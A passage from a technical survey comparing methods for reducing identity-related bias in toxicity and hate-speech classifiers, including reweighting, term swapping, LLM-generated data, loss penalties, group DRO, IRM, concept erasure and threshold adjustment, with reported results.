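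With the network and comments of Dixon and colleagues, weighting reduced the false positive equality difference by 35%, slightly more than adding text did. AUC on ordinary comments fell from 0.960 to 0.956. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on Civil Comments, weighting reduced the difference from 3.09 to 0.09. Adding 15,249 comments from the Wikipedia set reduced it to 0.18. However, these results are for template sentences, and the weighted network wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones, so any disparity was likely to be small.

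The theory behind the weights assumes that the real dataset was drawn from an ideal set of comments, in which toxicity is unrelated to the group mentioned, and that selection depended only on each comment's label and identity terms. But people attack gay people more than most groups, so a website's comments will not look like the ideal set. Weighting also reduces each toxic comment containing "gay" to a sixth of its normal weight, and a classifier learns to recognise attacks on gay people from these comments. Template sentences such as "I hate all gay people" are too easy to classify to show whether this does any harm.

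According to Conversation AI, the winners of the 2019 Kaggle competition also weighted comments by identity. But in Surana's more recent experiments with DistilBERT, giving rare groups extra weight pushed many more harmless comments about white people above a toxicity score of 0.9.

Developers can also change the balance by choosing which comments to include, but this can increase false positives and widen the gap between groups. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) built a training set from Civil Comments and paraphrased templates. Half the comments were toxic, both among those that mentioned an identity and among the rest, which made toxic comments about six times as common as in the original data. Their best network's false positive rate rose from 3% to 11% on comments that mention an identity, and from 1% to 6% on the others. They took the fall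 in the ratio of these rates, from 3 to just under 2, as a reduction in bias, but the gap widened from 2 percentage points to 5.

### Swapping identity terms

Another way to break the link between a group and toxicity is to copy the training comments, changing the group mentioned but keeping the label. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, did this with words for men and women. They used 18,000 tweets that other researchers had found by searching for terms such as "feminazi". A third of the tweets were labelled sexist. Classifiers trained on this data classified "You are a good woman" as sexist.

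The test consisted of 576 pairs of template sentences that differed only in gender. For one type of network, a GRU, swapping reduced the gap in false positive rates between the two genders from 25 percentage points to 4, and the gap in false negative rates from 30 to 4. AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.879 on ordinary tweets and rose only from 0.633 to 0.657 on the templates. The network still made many mistakes on the templates, but they were spread more evenly between the male and female sentences.

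Park and colleagues improved the template AUC to 0.768 by training the network first on 60,000 tweets from a less biased dataset and then on the swapped tweets. However, the false positive gap was 9.5 points, larger than with swapping alone, and AUC on ordinary tweets fell further, to 0.862.

Swapping is harder with more groups, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues point out that it is impractical with dozens. As in counterfactual tests, a swapped sentence can also be nonsense or need a different label. The hate speech test HateCheck has 553 sentence templates that target a group. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), 132 of these exist for only some of the seven groups covered. They include 81 about reclaimed slurs and 30 about words that are slurs in only one of their senses. The relevant groups also differ between countries. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech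 Detection* (2025), which generates swapped sentences for fine-tuning, treats Sikhs as irrelevant to hate speech in the Netherlands, though an English list includes them.

### Why deleting identity terms does not work

Deleting the identity terms prevents the classifier from reacting to them, but it can also remove what makes a comment toxic. "I hate all Muslims" and "I hate all Mondays" could become the same sentence, and the classifier would then have to flag both or neither. This is one reason the model that Garg and colleagues trained to ignore identity terms missed toxic comments that their ordinary model caught.

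Deleting whole comments has a similar drawback. Reichert and colleagues varied the number of toxic comments mentioning an identity in their training data, and the network's AUC was lowest when there were none. Among the Civil Comments that raters had checked for identities, about 73% of the toxic comments mentioned an identity according to at least one rater. A classifier trained without them would have few examples of the attacks it has to recognise. Deletion may not even reduce the disparity in a pretrained model, since Steed and colleagues found that it left the pattern of errors almost unchanged.

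### What a list of terms misses

Methods that start from a list of terms overlook comments that refer to a group in other words, such as "people who do not believe in any god", an example from Borkan and colleagues. If most comments with such a phrase were toxic, adding harmless sentences about atheists would not directly correct the imbalance. Zhang, Bai and colleagues avoided this problem on Civil Comments by using the raters' identity labels to calculate the weights. But they tested the result only on template sentences that contain listed terms, so the test could not measure this benefit.

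A network can still flag harmless comments about a group on the list if the added sentences are too alike. Reichert and colleagues tested their network on 1,984 tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mention an identity, all of which they assumed were harmless. It flagged 6.9% of them, while Perspective flagged 10.3%. But the network flagged 78 tweets that Perspective did not, including one that wished Muslims a peaceful Ramadan. The researchers attribute this to the small number of training comments about religion and sexuality, and to the narrow range of their added comments, which paraphrased a few templates.

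### Filtering and relabelling

Some methods don't need a list. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) filtered a set of 86,000 tweets by difficulty, reasoning that a model can get easy examples right by relying on misleading shortcuts. They recorded how confident a model was in each tweet's correct label during training, kept the third of the tweets with the lowest confidence, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on them.

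The false positive rate on tweets with neutral mentions of minorities fell from 10.2% to 6.3%, compared with 9.3% when training on a random third of the data. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 94.2% to 94.5%. Training on the easiest third instead lowered the false positive rate further, to 5.9%, although identity terms were more strongly linked to toxicity in that third than in the full data. The strength of this link in the training data is therefore not enough to predict a classifier's disparity. The model trained on the easiest third was also worse at recognising toxic tweets with identity terms.

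Filtering did not help with tweets containing slurs or reclaimed words such as "queer". Their false positive rate stayed between 83% and 86% whichever third of the training data the researchers kept. These percentages are consistent with a test set containing only 14 harmless tweets of this kind, so they are a weak estimate of how often such mistakes happen.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct labels, but to reduce bias against tweets in African-American English (AAE). This bias depends on a tweet's dialect rather than on which group it mentions. The researchers took each AAE tweet labeled toxic and had GPT-3 rewrite it in white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the rewrite harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless.

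Relabeling changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50. A RoBERTa model trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE tweets, down from 16.8%. The best rate with filtering was 13.7%. The test set kept its original labels, so some of the remaining errors may be the raters' mistakes.

To test more directly how the classifier treats writers, Zhou and colleagues used tweets by people who had stated their race. The original model flagged 12.6% of tweets by African Americans and 7.2% of tweets by white people. Relabelling the data narrowed this gap from 5.4 points to 3.7, while training on only the hardest third of the data left it at 5.3. The researchers assume that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

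The rewriting step is questionable because GPT-3 sometimes changed more than the dialect. In one published example, it replaced a word that can be a slur, depending on the speaker, with "guy", and the classifier may have reacted to the milder word. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice and recommend raters who speak AAE. *ModelCitizens* (2025) applies a similar idea to the groups that posts mention. Annotators from inside and outside the targeted group relabelled 2,520 machine-written posts from ToxiGen.

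### Text written by language models

Language models can now write training comments about groups that datasets rarely cover. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2024) compared this with much simpler methods. They started with 1,000 social media posts and enlarged the set to about 31,000. The simplest method repeated the posts, and another randomly replaced, inserted, moved or deleted words in them. They also had language models, including Google's T5, write new posts.

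The table gives F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts caught. Higher is better, and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | All posts | Religion | Disability | Origin | Age |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 posts | 0.652 | 0.485 | 0.698 | 0.497 | 0.545 |
| Same posts repeated | 0.653 | 0.571 | 0.732 | 0.568 | 0.555 |
| Random word edits | 0.714 | 0.601 | 0.799 | 0.582 | 0.589 |
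| Posts written by fine-tuned T5 | 0.696 | 0.566 | 0.771 | 0.567 | 0.584 |
| Half edits, half T5 | 0.722 | 0.628 | 0.808 | 0.596 | 0.588 |

On posts about religion, repeating the original 1,000 posts did just as well as using T5, and both did much better than the original posts alone. Random edits beat T5 for every group in the table, and the mixture was best for every group except age. The new posts didn't have to be realistic to be useful. When T5 was prompted differently, annotators judged none of the posts they read to be realistic, but the classifier trained on its posts did slightly better overall than the T5 classifier in the table.

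T5 is an old, small model. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used eight newer models to write short monologues by fictional characters about 34 groups. From these they built a training set of 67,452 texts, with about 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless ones for each group. They then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and tested it on the 12 groups it had handled worst. Without fine-tuning, its average F1 was 28.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on roughly 2,000 texts about the group being tested raised the average to 55.6, and training on all the groups raised it to 79.9.

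The last comparison favours the full set, which has over 30 times as many texts. A fairer test fine-tuned DeBERTa on 10,000 texts from one generator and varied the number of groups they covered. In the paper's table, average F1 rose from 72.4 with five groups to 74.7 with 34, but the increase given in the accompanying text is 6.7 points. Covering more groups therefore seems to help, but by an uncertain amount.

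Although each group had the same number of training texts, Qwen's F1 after training on the full set was 87.9 for immigrants and 86.6 for Muslims, but 68.0 for gay people and 67.1 for Asian people. Because F1 combines false alarms with missed toxic comments, these figures don't measure how often the model flags harmless remarks about each group. *ToxiGAN* (2026) adds machine-written toxic text to the training data of BERT and RoBERTa and has the best average F1 among the methods it compares, but its F1 scores have the same limitation.

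Machine-written abuse also differs from human-written abuse. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, found that language models used a small, repetitive vocabulary of insults. Models trained to rewrite toxic comments politely did up to 30% worse when trained on this text instead of human text. A classifier trained on it might likewise recognise those few insults and miss others.

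Refusals by language models can further skew the training data they generate. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) notes that models' tendency to refuse to write certain kinds of abuse carries over into the datasets they produce. In the work by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku produced usable text for 12% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 8B for 99%, so a dataset generated by a single model could largely reflect that model's safety training.

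Labels can also pass on bias. Zhang, Yang and colleagues labeled a text hateful if at least four of six models did, including two moderation tools from OpenAI and Meta. In a sample of 400 texts, these labels matched the majority of three human raters 87% of the time. But if most of the models over-flag harmless remarks about gay people, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to do the same, even if the dataset covers all groups evenly.

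## Reducing disparities by changing the training objective or the embeddings

Training a classifier means reducing its loss, which measures how far its scores are from the labels. Ordinary training reduces the average loss over all comments, so the classifier learns to rely on any cue that lowers the average, including the word "gay". Developers can leave the comments unchanged and modify the loss so that relying on identity terms increases it. They can also edit the embeddings so that less information about identity reaches the last layer.

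### Penalising different scores for the same sentence

In 2018, Garg and colleagues built the counterfactual test into training. For each comment x, the program swaps the identity terms at random to make a second version x′, and the difference between the two logits becomes part of the loss:

loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here J is the ordinary loss, f(x) is the score, g(x) is the logit and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is called counterfactual logit pairing. The baseline scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, which correspond to logits of 3.9 and −3.9. The ordinary loss for the wrong score on the first sentence is about 3.9. With λ = 1, the difference between the two logits adds a penalty of 7.8, twice the loss from the error itself. After training with λ = 5, both sentences scored 0.14.

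The table gives the average counterfactual gap on short harmless comments, and the average difference in error rates between two identity terms.

| Training | Gap, terms used in training | Gap, held-out terms | Difference in false positive rates | Difference in true positive rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| One placeholder for all identity terms | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
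| Swapped copies added to the data | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Strong pairing almost eliminates the gap for the 35 terms used in training but barely reduces it for other terms, so the network has mostly learned about particular words rather than a general rule about groups. Strong pairing also halves the differences in false positive rates but widens the differences in true positive rates. The weakest penalty improves every measure a little.

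The average cosine similarity between the network's embeddings of two identity terms rose from 0.25 to 0.87, so the network treats the terms almost as synonyms and can hardly distinguish "That's so gay" from "That's so straight". Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by pairing only harmless comments, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because both kinds of comment use the same embeddings. This network missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught, and caught only 20 that the baseline had missed. AUC on the whole test set stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, so it did not reflect this problem.

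### Penalising the importance of group names

A word can be an insult in one sentence and a description in another, so a classifier should be able to react to it in some contexts. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, penalised only the effect that a group name has regardless of context. They measured the importance of a word w as

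φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)],

where s(x) is how strongly the classifier favours "hate" over "not hate". The average covers many versions of the comment in which a language model has replaced the words around w. The loss is then

loss = ordinary loss + α Σ φ(w)²,

summed over the group names in the comment.

For the comment "I despise gay people", the program might generate "I met gay people" and "I teach gay people", delete "gay" from each, and record how much the score changes. If the word raises the score in most versions, the penalty is large. The classifier's score can still depend on "despise" and "gay" appearing together, because that combination will be rare among the generated versions. A simpler variant deletes the word from the original comment only, which penalises its effect in every context.

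Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab. They measured false positives on 12,500 New York Times articles that contain the 25 listed group names, assuming that none of the articles is hate speech. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Training | F1 on Gab | Share of hateful posts caught | Articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 66.8% | 22.2% |
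| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 60.1% | 10.2% |
| Penalty in the original context | 64.1 | 69.7% | 10.6% |
| Penalty across contexts, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0% | 16.8% |
| Penalty across contexts, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4% | 9.9% |

With α = 1, the penalty more than halves the false positives. It flags about as few articles as deletion does but catches nine percentage points more of the hateful posts. The differences in F1 between this version and ordinary BERT are small enough to be chance. (Jin and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in their experiments with two rounds of fine-tuning.)

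The penalty doesn't improve overall accuracy on every dataset. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to Wikipedia comments in 2021, F1 fell from 0.768 to 0.755. The method also depends on its list of names. All the New York Times articles contain listed names, so testing on them can't show how the method affects a group that the developers left off the list.

### Spreading attention without a list

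Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested that case on English tweets about women. They removed "woman" and "women" from the list and trained with Kennedy and colleagues' penalty. On template sentences, subgroup AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.686, below the 0.710 of ordinary BERT. F1 for hateful tweets fell from 60.5 to 43.7. The test is extreme because the whole dataset is about the group whose words are missing, but it is easy to leave a group off the list by mistake.

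Their own method applies to every word, and works on the weights with which each BERT layer mixes the vectors of a comment. If a word puts nearly all the weight on itself, its vector reflects little context. Entropy measures how widely the weights a₁, a₂, … are spread:

H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ

In a four-word comment, a word that puts 97% of its weight on itself and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of 0.17. Equal weights give the maximum, 1.39. (Attanasio and colleagues first transform the weights in a way that narrows this range.) They average H over the words in each layer and subtract the total from the loss:

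loss = ordinary loss − α × (sum over layers of average H)

The classifier can then lower its loss by making every word's vector depend on more of the comment. Subgroup AUC on the templates rose from 0.710 to 0.801, and F1 for hateful tweets stayed at about 70. On Italian tweets, AUC rose only from 0.473 to 0.486, and both scores are worse than guessing.

Attanasio and colleagues also report average BPSN and BNSP AUCs, but on such templates the two averages contain the same information. If every term has the same number of sentences, both averages compare each term's toxic sentences with the harmless sentences of every other term. They therefore can't distinguish a reduction in over-flagging from a reduction in missed abuse.

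The words with the lowest entropy in ordinary BERT were mostly insults and slurs, along with a few others such as "girls" and "okay". Many of the tweets whose classification the new method corrected contain coarse language used harmlessly, as in song lyrics. So part of the improvement comes from relying less on swear words, which is useful but does little to keep polite remarks about Muslims from being misclassified as toxic.

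Later tests on Civil Comments were less favourable. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared BERT with and without the entropy term. The table gives disparities in percentage points. For race and gender, the disparity is the difference between the two groups. For religion, it is the sum of the distances of the values for Christians, Muslims and Jews from their average.

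| Groups | False positives, ordinary | False positives, entropy term | False negatives, ordinary | False negatives, entropy term |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black and white people | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.7 |
| Women and men | 0.0 | 0.1 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| Three religions | 5.8 | 5.0 | 30.9 | 26.5 |

None of the debiasing methods in this comparison improved every measure for every set of groups. The small false positive disparities do not rule out over-flagging, because Wang and colleagues compare groups with one another and not with the background. If a classifier over-flags comments about Black people and comments about white people equally, which can easily happen, the disparity is zero.

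Penalizing the importance of identity terms worked better. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of measuring importance, and the penalties consistently reduced the disparity in false negatives for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. However, they chose the strength of the penalty separately for each fairness measure, so a single classifier may not achieve all of these improvements.

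Such a penalty can also make a developer's bias audit less reliable. After training with a penalty on attention, attention weights became much less useful for identifying which predictions depended on identity. Deleting the identity term and measuring the change in score still worked for this purpose. Developers should therefore check for bias with a different measure of importance from the one used in training.

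Prompting a model involves no training loss to change, but Wang and colleagues got a similar effect by adding a fairness instruction to Qwen3-4B's prompt. The instruction reduced the false positive disparity between religions from 21.1 to 4.7 points and raised accuracy from 77.5% to 80.5%, but it widened the false negative disparity between women and men from 3.7 to 5.2 points.

### Training for the worst-off group

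The methods so far penalise reactions to particular words. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, works with the errors themselves. It replaces the average loss over all comments with the average loss of whichever group g currently fares worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of [average loss in group g],

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters. In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses. Suppose that 97 comments have a loss of 0.1 and the three comments about Muslims have a loss of 2. The ordinary average is only 0.16, and small improvements on the 97 can outweigh a large one on the three. Under group DRO, the loss is 2 until the classifier does better on those three.

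*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models whose test data differ from their training data, includes a version of Civil Comments. It divides comments into 16 overlapping groups, one for toxic and one for harmless comments about each of eight identities, and its main metric is accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. According to *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), ordinary training gave DistilBERT an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%, still well below the average, which fell to 89.9%.

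Group DRO needs to know which group each training comment belongs to, and raters have labelled identities for only part of Civil Comments. It also does nothing for a group that nobody defined. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, address this by having a second network sort comments into groups during training, though they apply the idea to BERT's prediction of hidden words and not to toxicity. (They also print a formula for group DRO that weights each group by its share of the batch. Taken literally, this is the ordinary average.)

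*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) favours parameter updates that help several groups at once. Its method beat the best of the original WILDS methods by 4 points in worst-group accuracy, and its average accuracy was close to that of ordinary training. According to the paper, this indicates that the classifier relies less on identity, but experiments from 2026 show that worst-group accuracy can also rise for other reasons.

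### Looking for cues that hold everywhere

A mention of gay people may be a strong sign of toxicity on one forum and a weak one on another, while an insult is probably a sign of toxicity on both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses such differences to decide which cues to trust. It divides the training data into environments, such as separate forums, and penalises a classifier whose logits are too large for one environment and too small for another:

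loss = Σ over environments e of [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

Φ is the classifier's logit and R_e is the average loss in environment e. The slope is zero if multiplying every logit by slightly more or less than 1 would not reduce the loss there.

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, built two training environments from Civil Comments. In each, half the comments were toxic and half mentioned a chosen group. Of the comments that mentioned the group, 80% were toxic in the first environment and 90% in the second. If mention of the group were the only cue, the ideal logits for these comments would be 1.39 and 2.20. A classifier trained on both environments would output about 1.73, which is wrong in both, so invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises reliance on this cue. They reversed the correlation in the test environment,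 where only 10% of comments that mentioned the group were toxic.

| Group mentioned | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, IRM | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary | Equalized-odds gap, IRM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 points | 29.8 points |
| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 points | 32.5 points |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 points | 23.6 points |
| People with mental illness or learning disabilities | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 points | 25.0 points |

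IRM narrowed the equalized-odds gap (measured here as the average of the differences in false positive and false negative rates) for all four groups, though only slightly for the last, and raised accuracy for the first three. However, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier unaffected by the reversed link could reach about 80%. They also used results from the test environment to choose the training settings, which a developer preparing for an unfamiliar forum could not do.

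IRM probably relied on comment length. Adragna and colleagues repeated the experiment with two simple embeddings: the sum of a comment's word vectors, which tends to grow with length, and their average, which does not. IRM was 62.3% accurate with the sum and exactly 50% with the average. Length was equally informative in both training environments, so the penalty did not discourage relying on it. If short comments are more often toxic, as in the Wikipedia data, a classifier that relies on length will tend to flag short harmless ones, such as "I am a gay man".

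More varied training environments might help invariant risk minimization (IRM) identify false cues such as comment length, but IRM has not done well on the standard benchmark, CivilComments. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT on the WILDS version of this dataset and found ordinary training competitive with IRM in worst-group accuracy, even after adding errors to the labels.

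### Teaching the classifier about identity

Some researchers have tried to give the classifier more information about identity, so that it can separate the subject of a comment from its tone. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, trained one network to predict both toxicity and which of nine identities a comment mentions:

loss = Σ β [α × (toxicity loss) + (1 − α) × (sum of the nine identity losses)]

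α is 0.6, and the weight β is 3 for harmless comments that mention an identity and 1 for all others. The hope is that in "gay people are gross", the network will use "gay" for the identity task and "gross" for the toxicity task.

On 1.8 million Civil Comments, the power mean of the nine subgroup AUCs rose from 0.933 for the best ordinary network to 0.941. BPSN AUC for comments about gay, Black, Muslim and Jewish people rose by about 5–7%. A version that predicted five kinds of toxicity instead of identities did not improve results, so the identity labels probably helped. But tripling the weight of harmless comments that mention identities is itself a remedy for over-flagging, and the paper doesn't test it separately from identity prediction.

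This loss trains the network to recognise identities better but does not stop it from using them to predict toxicity labels if they help. Vaidya and colleagues also warn that adding new identities to the model is difficult. Only 405,130 comments had labels for the nine identities it covers, and another network had to predict the labels for the rest.

SS-BERT, the model by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the loss the same but adds a rating of each comment's subjectivity to the input. They noticed that when BERT wrongly flagged a comment with an identity term, the comment was usually more factual than the toxic comments it flagged correctly. They therefore used the program TextBlob to rate each comment from 0 (factual) to 1 (personal opinion), and added the rating to the comment as an extra token whose vector is the rating repeated 768 times. The mask hides this token unless the comment contains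 one of 25 identity terms, so the rating affects only comments with those terms.

The gains were small. On Wikipedia comments, the average number of false positives fell from 750 to 738, while false negatives rose from 168 to 170. On the larger of two Twitter datasets, false positives fell from 227 to 214, and false negatives rose from 78 to 81. Only 6% of the Wikipedia comments contain a listed term, which limits the method's effect.

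Subjectivity is also an unreliable guide to abuse, because people often express personal feelings when writing about their own faith or sexuality, and racist comments can be written in an impersonal style. TextBlob gave a subjectivity rating of 0.9 to a comment hoping that an attack would not cause hatred of Muslims, and SS-BERT flagged it. TextBlob gave 0 to a comment linking a lack of compassion to a lack of "white blood", and SS-BERT missed it.

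### Removing identity from the embedding

Adversarial training reverses the sign of the identity loss. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict identity from the embedding, while the classifier learns to predict toxicity and make the adversary fail:

classifier's loss = (toxicity loss) − λ × (adversary's identity loss)

Adversarial training penalises an embedding that reveals identity, whereas Vaidya and colleagues reward one. When Jin and colleagues used adversarial training to hide whether a tweet was in African-American English, the final classifier flagged only slightly fewer tweets in the dialect. The method can only hide identity from the adversary used in training, so a stronger network may still detect it.

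Linear erasure edits the vectors directly. Like SentDebias, INLP subtracts each vector's projection onto a chosen direction. SentDebias chooses the directions in which matched sentences vary most, whereas INLP trains a linear classifier to predict identity and removes the direction the classifier uses. INLP then trains a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeats the process until no linear classifier can predict identity.

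Each round of INLP can also remove useful information. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), INLP left some linear trace of gender in a set of static word embeddings even after removing 20 directions. A method that trained the edit and a linear classifier against each other needed to remove only one direction. Non-linear classifiers could still predict gender from the resulting embeddings with over 90% accuracy.

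*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated rounds with a single formula. It provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting the chosen attribute, and changes the vectors as little as possible. The condition for this is that the average vector is the same in both groups:

average of h when A = 1 equals average of h when A = 0.

This guarantee pushes a toxicity classifier towards statistical parity, even when comments about one group are more often toxic. A linear last layer calculates the logit as w·h + b, so if the average vectors are equal, the average logits are equal too. Suppose that 30% of comments about Muslims are toxic, compared with 10% of the background. An accurate classifier should give comments about Muslims higher logits on average, but a linear one can't after erasure.

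Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the whole distribution of vectors the same for every group, so that even non-linear classifiers can't identify the group. If this succeeded completely, any classifier using the vectors would flag the same share of comments about each group, which is statistical parity. Better erasure would make the problem worse unless the developer first balanced the toxic and harmless comments about each group.

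### Several methods on the same comments

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) compared several of these approaches on the WILDS version of Civil Comments. They had a language model propose suspicious patterns in the text, wrote each one as a short test that a program can run, and kept those that affected the classifier's predictions when edited out. Six of the ten patterns contain identity terms, which together cover all of the benchmark's eight identities except male and female.

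They used these patterns in place of human identity labels. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining balances comments by label and by whether they match a pattern. LEACE erases the patterns from the embedding. In a product of experts, a small model predicts the label from the patterns alone, and the main classifier learns what the small model can't predict. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

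| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last layer retrained | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole model retrained on balanced groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | 64.6% |

Retraining the last layer works best for both BERT and RoBERTa, though with BERT its average accuracy is 91.0%, compared with 92.6% for ordinary training. Its worst-group accuracy matches the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained with human identity labels. It also slightly exceeds the 70.0% for group DRO, but that figure comes from the smaller DistilBERT. LEACE improves on ordinary training by 6 points with BERT and 9 with RoBERTa. With ordinary training, RoBERTa scores lower than BERT, so better pretraining did not weaken the link between identity and toxicity here.

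Another of their experiments casts doubt on what the benchmark measures. As a baseline, Ravuru and Srivastava replaced their identity patterns with the ten words most strongly associated with a label, all of them insults. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups defined by these words raised worst-group accuracy to 64.8%, though results varied widely between runs. In the product of experts, worst-group accuracy was 69.3% with the insults and 66.0% with the identity patterns. Worst-group accuracy can therefore improve a good deal without correcting for identity. Balancing toxic and harmless comments makes a classifier flag more comments, which raises worst-group accuracy if the worst group consists of toxic comments.

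### Ignoring identity or reading it in context

The worst group for the product of experts that suppressed identity patterns was almost certainly a toxic one. For all eight identities, this version was more accurate on harmless comments than the version with insults, and less accurate on toxic comments. If its worst group had been harmless, the version with insults would have had an even lower worst-group accuracy, but it had a higher one. So the version that suppressed identity missed about a third of the toxic comments about at least one group. Ravuru and Srivastava also attribute the trade-off to weakening the link between identity and toxicity, which protects harmless speech about a group but hides some attacks on it.

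Strong logit pairing, erasure and adversarial training are designed to make the classifier's output independent of which group a comment names. Multi-task learning and SS-BERT leave identity information available and are designed to improve how the classifier uses it. The penalty by Kennedy and colleagues falls in between, since it suppresses a group name's general effect but not its effect in combination with other words.

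Their results on Gab are the clearest evidence that using context is better than ignoring identity, since the penalty caught more hateful posts than deletion did at almost the same rate of false alarms. The advantage may be smaller for hateful posts that don't use abusive words. Kennedy and colleagues cite a post that defends an insult to Haiti and Africa as "simply speaking the truth", which a classifier can recognise as hateful only by connecting several sentences and knowing the background.

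Combining debiasing methods has had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added Kennedy and colleagues' penalty to SS-BERT, F1 fell on all four of their datasets, including from 0.769 to 0.757 on Wikipedia comments. SS-BERT uses identity terms as a signal to consider subjectivity, while the penalty reduces their influence. But Wang and colleagues found that combining importance penalties with older debiasing methods worked better than using either alone.

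Whether to use a strong penalty depends on which error a classifier already makes. It could help a lot if the model flags plain mentions of gay people, as the 2018 baseline did. By 2024, Perspective rarely flagged plain mentions of a group, and its main error was missing politely worded hatred. Making it less sensitive to identity would probably have caused it to miss more of that hatred.

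## Reducing disparities by adjusting scores and thresholds after training

Post-processing changes a model's scores, or the decisions based on them, without retraining the model. Websites that buy toxicity scores from an outside service, and so cannot retrain the model, can still use it. A developer who owns the model may also prefer it because it is faster. In the study by Baldini and colleagues, fine-tuning the largest models took up to a day on specialised chips, while the post-processing methods they tried ran in seconds or minutes on a laptop.

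### One threshold for every comment

The simplest adjustment is to move the threshold, and users of a scoring service often do this for reasons unrelated to fairness. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity in communities devoted to romance video games, used the Perspective thresholds that gave the highest F1 on its own labelled posts. These were 0.28 for the Chinese platform Weibo and 0.20 for Reddit, far below the Coral plugin's default of 0.8. Perspective once scored "I am a deaf person." at 0.44, so either of the study's thresholds would flag it, but Coral's default would not.

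A higher threshold can remove a disparity just by making the classifier flag fewer comments. For the eight invented comments used earlier to explain the metrics, a threshold of 0.8 satisfied equalized odds, but the classifier then missed half the toxic comments in each set. Baldini and colleagues found that tuning the threshold of a fine-tuned BERT sometimes gave a reasonable compromise between accuracy and fairness on Civil Comments but didn't help on HateXplain.

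A threshold cannot separate comments to which the classifier gives similar scores. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found no threshold that caught most hateful tweets without also flagging many others. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% on average were offensive but did not attack a protected group.

### Flipping decisions at random

Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalized odds, also gave a way to enforce it on a finished classifier. Their method takes the yes-or-no decisions and changes some of them at random. Each group has two probabilities: p is the chance of flagging a comment that the classifier flagged, and q is the chance of flagging one that it passed. The group's new error rates are

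new false positive rate = p × FPR + q × (1 − FPR)

new true positive rate = p × TPR + q × (1 − TPR).

With two groups, the method finds the four probabilities that make both rates equal across the groups with the lowest total loss from errors. The rates and the loss are sums of these probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly.

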